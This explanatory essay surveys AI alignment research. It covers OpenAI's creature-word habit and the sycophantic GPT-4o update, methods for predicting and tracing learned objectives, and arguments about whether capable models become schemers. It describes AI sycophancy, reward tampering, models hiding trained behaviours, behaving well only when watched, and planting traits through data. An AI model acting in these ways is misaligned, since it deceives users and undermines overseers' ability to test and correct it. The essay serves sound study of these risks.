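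The prompt instructed the model to use playful language, which might have kept the creature habit tied to that prompt, as an inoculation prompt is meant to do. But it didn't instruct the model to mention goblins. If the mechanism that Tan's team proposed for inoculation applies here, the model would still have learned most of the habit from training.

Later training may have spread the habit, since developers often reuse a model's answers as SFT data. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit. If such answers appear under ordinary prompts, the data are misspecified, because they directly teach the habit on those prompts.

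OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention them. The reward comparison and the parallel rise during training are good evidence that the Nerdy reward contributed. They don't show how much of the habit came from the reward rather than the reused answers. Measuring that would take a training run with only one of the two removed.

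### The sycophantic GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

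A user may give a thumbs-up because an answer was right or because it was pleasant to read. When an answer is both, the rating doesn't show which mattered, so the data are underspecified. When users prefer a flattering answer to a more accurate one, the ratings are misspecified by OpenAI's standard, because its rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. OpenAI says user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, so the data probably had both faults.

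OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the old rewards favoured an honest answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and each of two changes reduced that lead by 0.6. Either change alone would leave the honest answer ahead by 0.4, but both together would put the flattering one ahead by 0.2.

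OpenAI's tests before launch didn't reveal the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Those trials relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so a flattering model could do well in them for the same reason it did well in training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

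The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The reversal shows that the update made the model more sycophantic, but not which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately and then evaluated the combined model. To separate the effects of the three changes named above, it would have to compare eight versions of the model, one for each combination.

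## Predicting and testing which objective a model has learned

Retraining a model for every combination of suspected causes is too expensive for most developers, so they would like to predict what a model will learn from a dataset before training on it. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested how well this can be done. They fine-tuned models on one value at a time, such as giving honest feedback on creative work even when the user hopes for praise. They then measured how the models' adherence to other values changed, and whether anything measured before training could have predicted the changes. Such side effects can be harmful. The paper cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in which models trained to be warmer became more sycophantic and made more errors.

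### Measuring how one value affects another

Liu's team took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. For 49 of them, they found enough existing preference data to build a DPO dataset of 4,000 pairs in which one answer clearly fitted the value better. They also generated 5,000 supervised examples for each of the 66 values. They used both methods to train four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

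The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios, each with two possible actions and two values that recommend different ones. Each scenario is therefore a distinguishing example for a pair of values, and each value appears in about 340 of them on average. Another language model scored how well the chosen actions fitted each value, from 0 to 1. If the average score for a value was *a* before training and a′ afterwards, the effect of the training on that value is

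G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it fell.

For example, a model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the remaining gap, so G is 0.5. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.3, G is −0.5.

The team compared five ways of turning a value into a vector, a list of numbers with a direction. Two of them used only text, either the value's written description or example answers that support and oppose it. The other three used the model itself:

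- the difference between its average activations on supporting and opposing answers, which is the kind of vector used in preventative steering
- the difference in weights between a copy fine-tuned on supporting answers and one fine-tuned on opposing answers
- the direction in which DPO on these answers would push the activations

The prediction was that training on one value would help another more if their vectors pointed in more similar directions. Predictions from written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects, while the best activation-based method reached 0.45. Example answers made the text-based predictions much better, but they were still worse than the activation-based ones. The descriptions went through a small text-embedding model, so the 0.05 correlation doesn't show that a careful human reader would do as badly.

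Even a perfect method of this kind could reach only about 0.89, because vector similarity is symmetric, but training on honesty may affect tact differently from how training on tact affects honesty.

### What a correlation of 0.45 is worth

The table shows what these correlations mean for two decisions a developer might make, assuming that predictions and effects are jointly normal. In the last column, the developer tests only the 20% of values with the worst predicted effects.

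| Rank correlation | Chance of picking the worse of two side effects | Share of the worst-affected fifth that the developer finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 20% |
| 0.05 (descriptions) | 52% | 22% |
| 0.45 (best activation-based method) | 65% | 42% |
| 0.89 (ceiling) | 86% | 75% |

With 66 values, a developer who tested the 13 predicted to be worst affected would find about five of the 13 that actually are, compared with two or three by guessing. This is useful for deciding what to test first, or for comparing many draft datasets when training on all of them would cost too much. It can't replace testing, because the developer would still miss more than half of the worst effects. The correlation covers all pairs of values together, so predictions for a particular training value may be more or less accurate.

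The vectors may also help developers choose which values to combine. Liu's team trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different lists of six values. They then inserted into the conversation a message that violated the trained values, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models were more likely to return if the six values had similar activation vectors, with a correlation of 0.43. For similarity between the values' written descriptions, the correlation was 0.12, which could be due to chance. The activation-based similarities agreed closely between base models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so a developer might be able to calculate them on a small model before training a large one.

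Liu's team built each dataset to express one value, so their experiments don't test whether the vectors can predict which objective a model will learn from data that fits two, like the GCD conversations. The vectors might still help to predict the side effects of each objective. Zhang's team also made predictions from activations before fine-tuning, but they predicted which questions would get worse answers rather than which rule the model would adopt.

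### A test plan for rivals that have names

After training, a developer who can name the rival objectives can extend the two-rule test from the earlier experiments to more rules. Each rule must give a definite answer to every test prompt, and each pair of rules must disagree on at least one group of prompts. The developer should write down the predictions before running the test, because people can explain almost any pattern of answers after seeing it.

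For the maths assistant, a small test might use five groups of 100 prompts. The user proposes a wrong answer in four groups, which cover every combination of subject and claimed expertise, and the right answer in the fifth. As in Azarbal's experiment, the developer uses only questions that the model gets right when asked plainly. The table shows how often a model following each rule would confirm the user's answer, and the last column gives an invented result.

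| Test prompts | Answer correctly | Agree with the user | Defer to claimed experts | Catch errors in arithmetic only | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, arithmetic, no claim of expertise | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Wrong, arithmetic, claimed expert | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| Wrong, other subject, no claim of expertise | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 61% |
| Wrong, other subject, claimed expert | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
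| Right, mixed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The last row is there to catch a model that objects to everything, which would otherwise look exactly like one that answers correctly.

In this result, claimed expertise raises the confirmation rate by an average of 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so it may have no effect. Moving from arithmetic to other subjects raises the rate by 50 points, with the same margin. "Catch errors in arithmetic only" is therefore the closest of the four rules, but it predicts a 100% confirmation rate in the third and fourth rows, where the model confirmed fewer than 70% of the answers. The developer should read the prompts on which the model did correct the user, because they may share a feature that the plan did not include.

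The experimenter should also run the same 500 prompts on the model from before fine-tuning. If that model already confirmed 60% of wrong answers outside arithmetic, the new data didn't cause the habit, though it didn't remove it either. Repeating the fine-tuning with several different seeds would show whether the result comes from the dataset or is specific to one run.

A hundred prompts per group are plenty to tell 0% from 100%, but too few to rule out rare failures. If a model makes no mistakes on 100 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

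A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it would with real users, which makes behavioural evidence less reliable. Monitoring the model in use can partly check for this, but pre-deployment tests described in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicate that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

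### When nobody can name the rival

A test plan covers only the features its designer thought of. In the small case with four yes/no features, a test in which every user sounds confident covers only four of the eight kinds of input missing from the training data. Even if the model corrects every mistake in the test, 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 rules that fit the training data still fit the test results, including "correct confident users and agree with hesitant ones".

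Adding random prompts helps little if the feature is rare. Clarke's number-list model answered in German only when the prompt mentioned Michael. If one prompt in 10,000 contained such a cue, a random sample of 500 would have about a 5% chance of including one.

Researchers can instead look inside the model for a change that nobody predicted. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this without using the fine-tuning data. They gave 10,000 pieces of ordinary text to a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in its activations at each of the first five tokens. They then inserted these averages into a short prompt to see which words the model predicted next. Separately, they added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions.

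For example, one model was fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes. The difference pointed to words such as "culinary", even though it came from text unrelated to cooking. With the difference added to its activations, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something like a recipe.

Minder's team gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned on. They compared it with an agent that could only send prompts to the models. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

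| What the agent had | Found the broad objective (grade of at least 2) | Found specific details (grade of at least 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no test prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 test prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 test prompts | 39% | 1% |

The method is therefore good at finding the subject of narrow training data, which would help an outside auditor who hasn't seen the data. It is less useful to a developer who already has the data and wants to know which rule the model learned from it. In the models trained on bad advice, the agent could get a 2 just by recognising that the subject was medical. Only a higher grade would show that it had distinguished "give bad medical advice" from "harm users in general", and it reached a 4 in fewer than a third of all the models.

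The caveat about realism is more serious, because Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example shared the same subject, so the model could reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned models' activations along the difference with those of the original model. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training documents worse, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary web text better.

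More varied training data makes the traces fainter. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened them substantially, and when the two were mixed equally, no agent reached an average grade above 2. In one small Llama model, the added text also interfered with learning the false facts. Broad chat training left few traces or none, and realistic training on a specialised field left fainter traces than those in the test models. The 91% figure therefore comes from unusually easy cases, and production models train on the kind of varied data that makes this method fail.

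Later work has tried to make the test cases harder. Anthropic mixed general chat data into several of the datasets it used to develop introspection adapters, which are meant to make a model describe behaviours it has learned. It tested the adapters partly on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that were each given one of 14 behaviours, such as sycophantic deference, and trained not to admit to it.

### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

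Once a test has revealed an unwanted behaviour, data tracing tries to find the training examples that caused it. The simplest version compares two gradients. A training step of size η on an example z changes a behaviour score f by about

−η ∇f · ∇L(z),

where L(z) is the loss on that example. If η is 0.1, ∇f is (2, 1) and ∇L(z) is (−3, 1), the step changes f by −0.1 × (−6 + 1) = +0.5, so this example strengthens the behaviour. Influence functions make a similar estimate for the finished model, taking into account how the rest of the data would pull the weights back.

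Developers can't assume that they would recognise the examples with the highest influence scores as relevant. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) evaluated influence functions on language-model pretraining. The methods found relevant examples on average, but the kind and proportion of relevant examples depended on the phenomenon, the size of the model and the method.

Tracing is hardest when the evidence is spread thinly over many innocent-looking examples, as can happen when one model learns from another's answers. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) studied this with a dataset of answers from a teacher model told to favour a particular subject, and a matching set of clean answers. The details and figures that follow come from an AI-written summary of their post, Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026).

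The four subjects were Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student, and a filter had removed open references to the subject from the teacher's answers. GradDiff, a method that can be used without knowing the subject, described the four hidden signals as US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. These labels are close enough for an investigator to know where to look.

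An investigator who already knows the subject can use other methods to choose which answers to replace with their clean versions. The table shows how often the student mentioned the subject after training on the altered data. In the first experiment, the researchers replaced 1% of the teacher's biased answers with clean ones. In the second, they started with clean answers and replaced half of them with biased ones.

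| How the answers were chosen | Mentions after removing 1% of the bias | Mentions after adding 50% bias |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic (the new method) | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC (an existing method) | 37% | 9% |
| A language model's judgement | 54% | 5% |
| At random | 61% | 0% |

Without any replacement, the rate was 63%. SwapMagic roughly halved that rate by changing one answer in a hundred, while changing the same number at random had almost no effect. In the second experiment, a well-chosen half of the biased answers had at least as much effect as all of them, which is a useful check on the method. Someone could also use the same method to plant a trait.

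Replacing answers generally worked better than deleting them. Similarly, Google DeepMind removed traits by switching the teacher model but not by dropping prompts. But developers often can't replace answers, because most real datasets don't include a clean version of every answer.

The method was slow and expensive to run, and Rosser's team thinks it may be hard to apply to frontier models. They also consider their test case unrealistically favourable, because the effect of changing a few examples was unusually easy to estimate. Their first attempts in more realistic settings failed.

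Similar problems have arisen in work on ordinary fine-tuning data. An Alignment Forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, describes attempts to remove broad behaviours by deleting the examples picked out by four families of tracing methods. The methods included classifiers trained on activations and a language model that read every document. Deleting the chosen examples often worked worse than deleting the same number at random.

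A list of training examples that plausibly caused a behaviour proves little until someone changes those examples, retrains the model and compares the results. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* applies this kind of test to a harmful behaviour that arose by itself when the OLMo 2 models went through DPO. For each tracing method, the team took the 30,000 highest-ranked preference pairs, either deleted them or swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and repeated DPO from the same starting model. They compared the results with a run on the unchanged data. Swapping trains the model against the behaviour, so a drop after swapping doesn't by itself show that the original pairs caused the behaviour. Deletion is therefore a better test of cause, though swapping may be more effective at reducing the behaviour.

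## Arguments about the motives of more capable models

Behavioural tests could fail to reveal the goal of a model that understands how developers train and test it, because such a model might have almost any goal and still behave well whenever it thinks someone is checking. The models that worry people most don't exist yet, so researchers have tried to predict their motives from general facts about training. "Motive" is used here like "objective", so saying that a model wants high reward means predicting that it will choose actions it expects to earn reward.

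### Three reasons to behave well

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A child inherits a large company and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some only want the child to be pleased with them, and some want control of the company for their own purposes. They all behave well while the child is choosing.

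*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins during an episode (roughly one training task). Several motives would lead the model to collect the coins.

| What the model wants | Why it collects coins in training | What it might do once it can get away with more |
|---|---|---|
| Gold coins in this episode | Coins are the goal | Collect coins |
| High reward | Coins bring reward | Tamper with the score |
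| Something long-term, such as as many paperclips as possible | Failing to collect them could lead developers to change or replace it | Seek power, then make paperclips |

Carlsmith calls a model with the last kind of motive a schemer. To scheme, a model must know that it is in training, have a goal that extends beyond the episode, and believe, correctly or not, that behaving well now will bring it power later. Carlsmith has doubts about the last condition, because training might keep changing the model's goal however well it behaves.

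Ordinary contrast examples can't rule out scheming, since a schemer would give the rewarded answer to any question it recognised as part of training. Developers can set traps in which the model seems able to misbehave unobserved, and Hubinger expects these to catch some early schemers. But retraining a model that falls for a trap is also underspecified, because the new examples fit both "don't scheme" and "be surer that nobody is watching". Hubinger guesses that gradient descent would produce the second, because it is a smaller change.

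### The counting argument

Carlsmith sets out the counting argument in four steps:

1. A model that wants what the designers reward, or wants reward itself, needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue it.
3. So among the possible models that do well in training, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

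Carlsmith doesn't rely on this strict version, because its last step treats every possible model as equally likely. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a customer who prefers Mexican food will still probably eat at a Mexican one. Training can also overcome a very lopsided count. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming one, and each step of gradient descent can rule out half of the remaining scheming goals. A hundred steps would then even the count, and a large training run may have more than a million.

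A vaguer version of the argument does persuade Carlsmith. Many different goals would lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good reason to think training avoids them all. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has gone through ordinary pretraining and RLHF on long, varied tasks. He calls this a gut guess.

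### Simplicity and speed

In his simplicity argument, Hubinger divides a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for planning, and an objective. Any capable model needs the first two, so only the objective differs. If the designers want something complicated, a model that shares their goal must contain either a full description of it or an exact pointer to it, such as "whatever these people intend". A schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal and work out what the designers want whenever it needs to. Its simplicity advantage therefore grows as the designers' goal becomes more complicated.

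Carlsmith tried to estimate the size of this advantage. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. This overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, if only to imitate it. The schemer saves only the extra parameters needed to point to a complicated concept instead of a simple one. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, an average pointer takes no more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the saving is about one twenty-billionth of the model.

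The speed argument favours the other motives, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning. It must work out that behaving well serves its goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to stop. Carlsmith supposes that a model can do 10,000 steps of computation in sequence and that deciding to play along takes ten of them, or 0.1%. He guesses that this extra computation counts against scheming more than simplicity counts in its favour, though he thinks larger influences, such as how early developers stop training, could outweigh both.

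Hubinger agrees that scheming is slower but doubts that this will prevent it. Developers build larger models because more computation gives better results. In one translation experiment, the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new data. A developer who penalised computation heavily enough to discourage scheming would therefore probably get a less useful model.

Hubinger also argues from the path that training takes. Early on, a model picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as going right instead of getting the coin. It also learns about the world, and eventually about its own training, until it has learned more about what the designers want than its goals reflect. Gradient descent could then correct those goals one by one, replace them with a pointer to what the designers want, or extend them into the long term. In the last case, the model would aim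 to get coins indefinitely, and would do whatever training rewards in order to get them later. Hubinger thinks extending the goals is the shortest route to high reward. Carlsmith asks whether gradient descent could extend them in small steps that each raise the reward. He adds that until the model understands training, a long-term goal can only lower its reward, so training should penalise such goals whenever they affect behaviour.

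### Does counting prove too much?

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that fit the examples has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of these functions give wrong answers on other pairs. If training picked among them at random, the network would fail on new sums, yet real networks learn to add. Researchers have found memorising networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training doesn't find these networks, even though they lie close to the ones it does find.

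Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we know of no reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. Similarly, counting goals, behaviours or weight settings can give different odds of scheming.

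In the comments on Belrose and Pope's post, Hubinger replied that we should count the ways of implementing a function, not the functions themselves. Suppose all programs have the same very large size, and any unused bits can take any value. A program that memorises the 992 sums needs about 14,000 bits to store them, at 14.3 bits each. If a program that adds takes 500 bits, it leaves over 13,000 more bits free, so programs that add outnumber those that memorise by more than 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ to 1. With this way of counting, the argument correctly predicts that networks learn to add.

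Another commenter argued that this corrected count still favours schemers. A schemer works out its training answers by planning rather than memorising them, so a program that contains "the goal is" followed by random bits will do well in training whatever goal those bits describe. "The goal is helpfulness" fixes some of those bits. If naming the designers' goal takes 50 bits, schemers would outnumber helpful models by 2⁵⁰ to 1. If scheming also needs 60 bits of extra machinery, helpful models would outnumber schemers by 2¹⁰ to 1. Nobody has measured either number for a neural network.

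Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that training gives a network a goal separate from the rest of what it learns. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on context, and a goal is only our summary of them. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. Where most small black dots are flies, both aims feed the frog equally well, so evolution can't select for one over the other. Belrose and Pope answer that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This answer works for frogs, but the argument about scheming concerns what a model does when it first has a real chance to seize power, and training can't safely include that situation.

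### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, reason from cause and effect rather than counting. They ask whether the behaviour a motive produces would cause training to strengthen that motive. To answer this, they draw a graph of the effects of a model's actions. A coding agent's actions affect the number of tests passed and the score from a reward model, which determine the reward. The reward then determines which motives still influence the model when people use it.

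Three kinds of motive do as well as possible under this model. The first is directed at selection itself or a close cause of it, such as reward. The second, which schemers have, is directed at something that selection makes possible, such as long-term power. The third is a combination of narrower motives, such as one for passing tests and another for pleasing the reward model, which together produce the behaviour that earns the most reward. The intended motive does as well as these only if the reward has no errors. If some tests are wrong, a model motivated to write correct code will earn less reward than one motivated to pass tests.

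Mallen and Shlegeris treat everything else that affects the outcome as an implicit prior. This includes habits from pretraining, simplicity, speed and the number of goals of each kind. It also includes how prominent the developers have made the intended motive, and the possibility that a schemer which only pursues reward in training will lose its unused long-term goal. They compare the result to Bayesian inference, where the prior still matters after the evidence is in. For example, if the prior odds are 9 to 1 for the intended motive over reward-seeking, and errors in the reward multiply the odds by 1.1 in favour of reward-seeking at each stage of training, the odds after one stage are still about 8 to 1 for the intended motive.

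| Stages of training | Odds if the reward has errors | Odds if the reward is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 for the intended motive | 9 to 1 for the intended motive |
| 10 | 3.5 to 1 for the intended motive | 9 to 1 for the intended motive |
| 50 | 13 to 1 for reward-seeking | 9 to 1 for the intended motive |

In the right-hand column, the data are underspecified, so the prior determines which objective the model learns. The middle column shows misspecification, where a good prior only delays the problem.

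Developers also select models by testing them before release. They can credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful, which a reward-seeker would accept. A schemer would see that accepting might prevent its release, so this test could remove reward-seekers and leave schemers. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out an AI's own reflection on its goals, which may be the main influence on its motives. AI systems that share memories might also pass motives on to one another, much as people do through culture, and these motives could change after training.

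### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

Even a model with no long-term goals can learn the wrong objective when people can't check its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that predicts what cameras will show and chooses actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, so a diamond could seem safe in the video after a thief had taken it. The AI might represent the theft internally, because it has to predict the effects of tampering.

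Developers could train a second component, a reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple scenes where people know the answer. Two reporters would fit this data perfectly. One translates what the AI has worked out, and the other predicts what a person who watched the video would say. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person.

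A developer can easily write contrast examples for the maths assistant, because anyone can check a greatest common divisor. A contrast example for the reporter would need the right answer to a question that people get wrong. If the labellers are also fooled, their labels will favour a reporter that imitates them. Experimenters can stage thefts and label them correctly, but the reporter might still imitate people in cases too complicated for anyone to stage or understand.

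The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or depend more on the AI's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that a person would consider possible given the video, then answers as if that situation were real. Its answers vary with the internal state but don't reveal the AI's latent knowledge. When imitating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the internal state into answers, this method is also simpler and faster, so a preference for simplicity or speed would favour this reporter over one that translates.

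### What the experiments say about these arguments

The experiments in earlier sections count against any argument that gives equal weight to every goal that fits the training data. Baines's two dispatcher models learned opposite motives from identical demonstrations because they had first been trained on different documents. Warstadt's models relied less on surface rules when they had more pretraining.

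Contrast data also worked much better than counting the rules that fit it would suggest. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post pointed out that moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels mostly fixed the agents' behaviour, even though a vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels. Others reply that these agents couldn't scheme, and that only a model that can plan around its own training can have almost any goal and still do well on every contrast example.

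Evidence from narrow fine-tuning supports both sides. Models trained on insecure code became harmful in unrelated conversations, so a model can learn the broader of two rules even when it is the worse one. But the harmful behaviour resembled characters from pretraining text, as the persona selection model would predict. Carlsmith notes that, on a strict simplicity argument, a model trained to collect coins should end up with the goal "maximise hydrogen" if that were the simplest long-term goal. He doubts this, and none of the experiments described here produced a goal so remote from both the training data and the pretraining text. Even the scheming that Mallen and Shlegeris report in Claude 3 Opus served animal welfare and harmlessness, which are recognisable human values.

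One of Belrose and Pope's own arguments is weaker. They expect networks to avoid scheming because networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But Clarke's number-list model switched to German only when a prompt mentioned Michael, so fine-tuning can teach a sharp change tied to one word, at least when the training examples point to that word.

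These results may not hold for long reinforcement learning. Most of the experiments used short fine-tuning, which leaves a model close to its starting point, so pretraining still has a large influence. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that influence to fade as developers optimise behaviour harder. They also suggest that many current models avoid some kinds of cheating only because they never tried them during training, and a longer run gives a model more chances to try. Baines's charter documents had a weaker effect when reinforcement learning followed them, which may be a sign of this fading. But beneficial-trait training shows that reinforcement learning can also strengthen good behaviour when it rewards the right things.

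### The best case on each side

Optimists can argue that training never starts from a random goal. On this view, a pretrained model already represents helpfulness and honesty, and developers reward it for following instructions long before it can plan against them. It would therefore want roughly the right things by the time it could scheme, and would have no reason to do so. Wheaton's estimate in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* rests partly on his expectation that developers will keep using pretraining and training models to follow directions within ethical limits. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* (2025), by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, adds that prominent pessimists offer no theory that data could refute. Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1%.

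Pessimists can make their case without the strict counting argument. They can grant that pretraining gives models a good start, but point out that developers then apply more and more reinforcement learning, with flawed rewards, to models that increasingly understand their situation. Developers will also correct the bad behaviour they notice, which favours models that are good at hiding it. Google's misplaced penalty seems to have had this effect on a model's written reasoning, and that didn't require any long-term goal. Even if a capable model behaves perfectly, its developers won't know why. Carlsmith considers that ignorance unacceptable in itself when so many of the goals that could explain the good behaviour would be dangerous.

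The odds implied by Carlsmith's 25% and Belrose and Pope's 0.1% differ by a factor of about 330. Some of that gap arises because Carlsmith assumes a model that already pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. Researchers could narrow the rest by giving copies of a model different documents about its motives, as Baines's team did, and measuring how much of the difference between the copies remains as reinforcement learning continues. If the difference disappeared even when the reward was correct, the optimists' case would be much weaker. If it lasted through training as long as a production model's, pessimists would have to rely more on errors in the reward and less on the number of goals that fit the training data.
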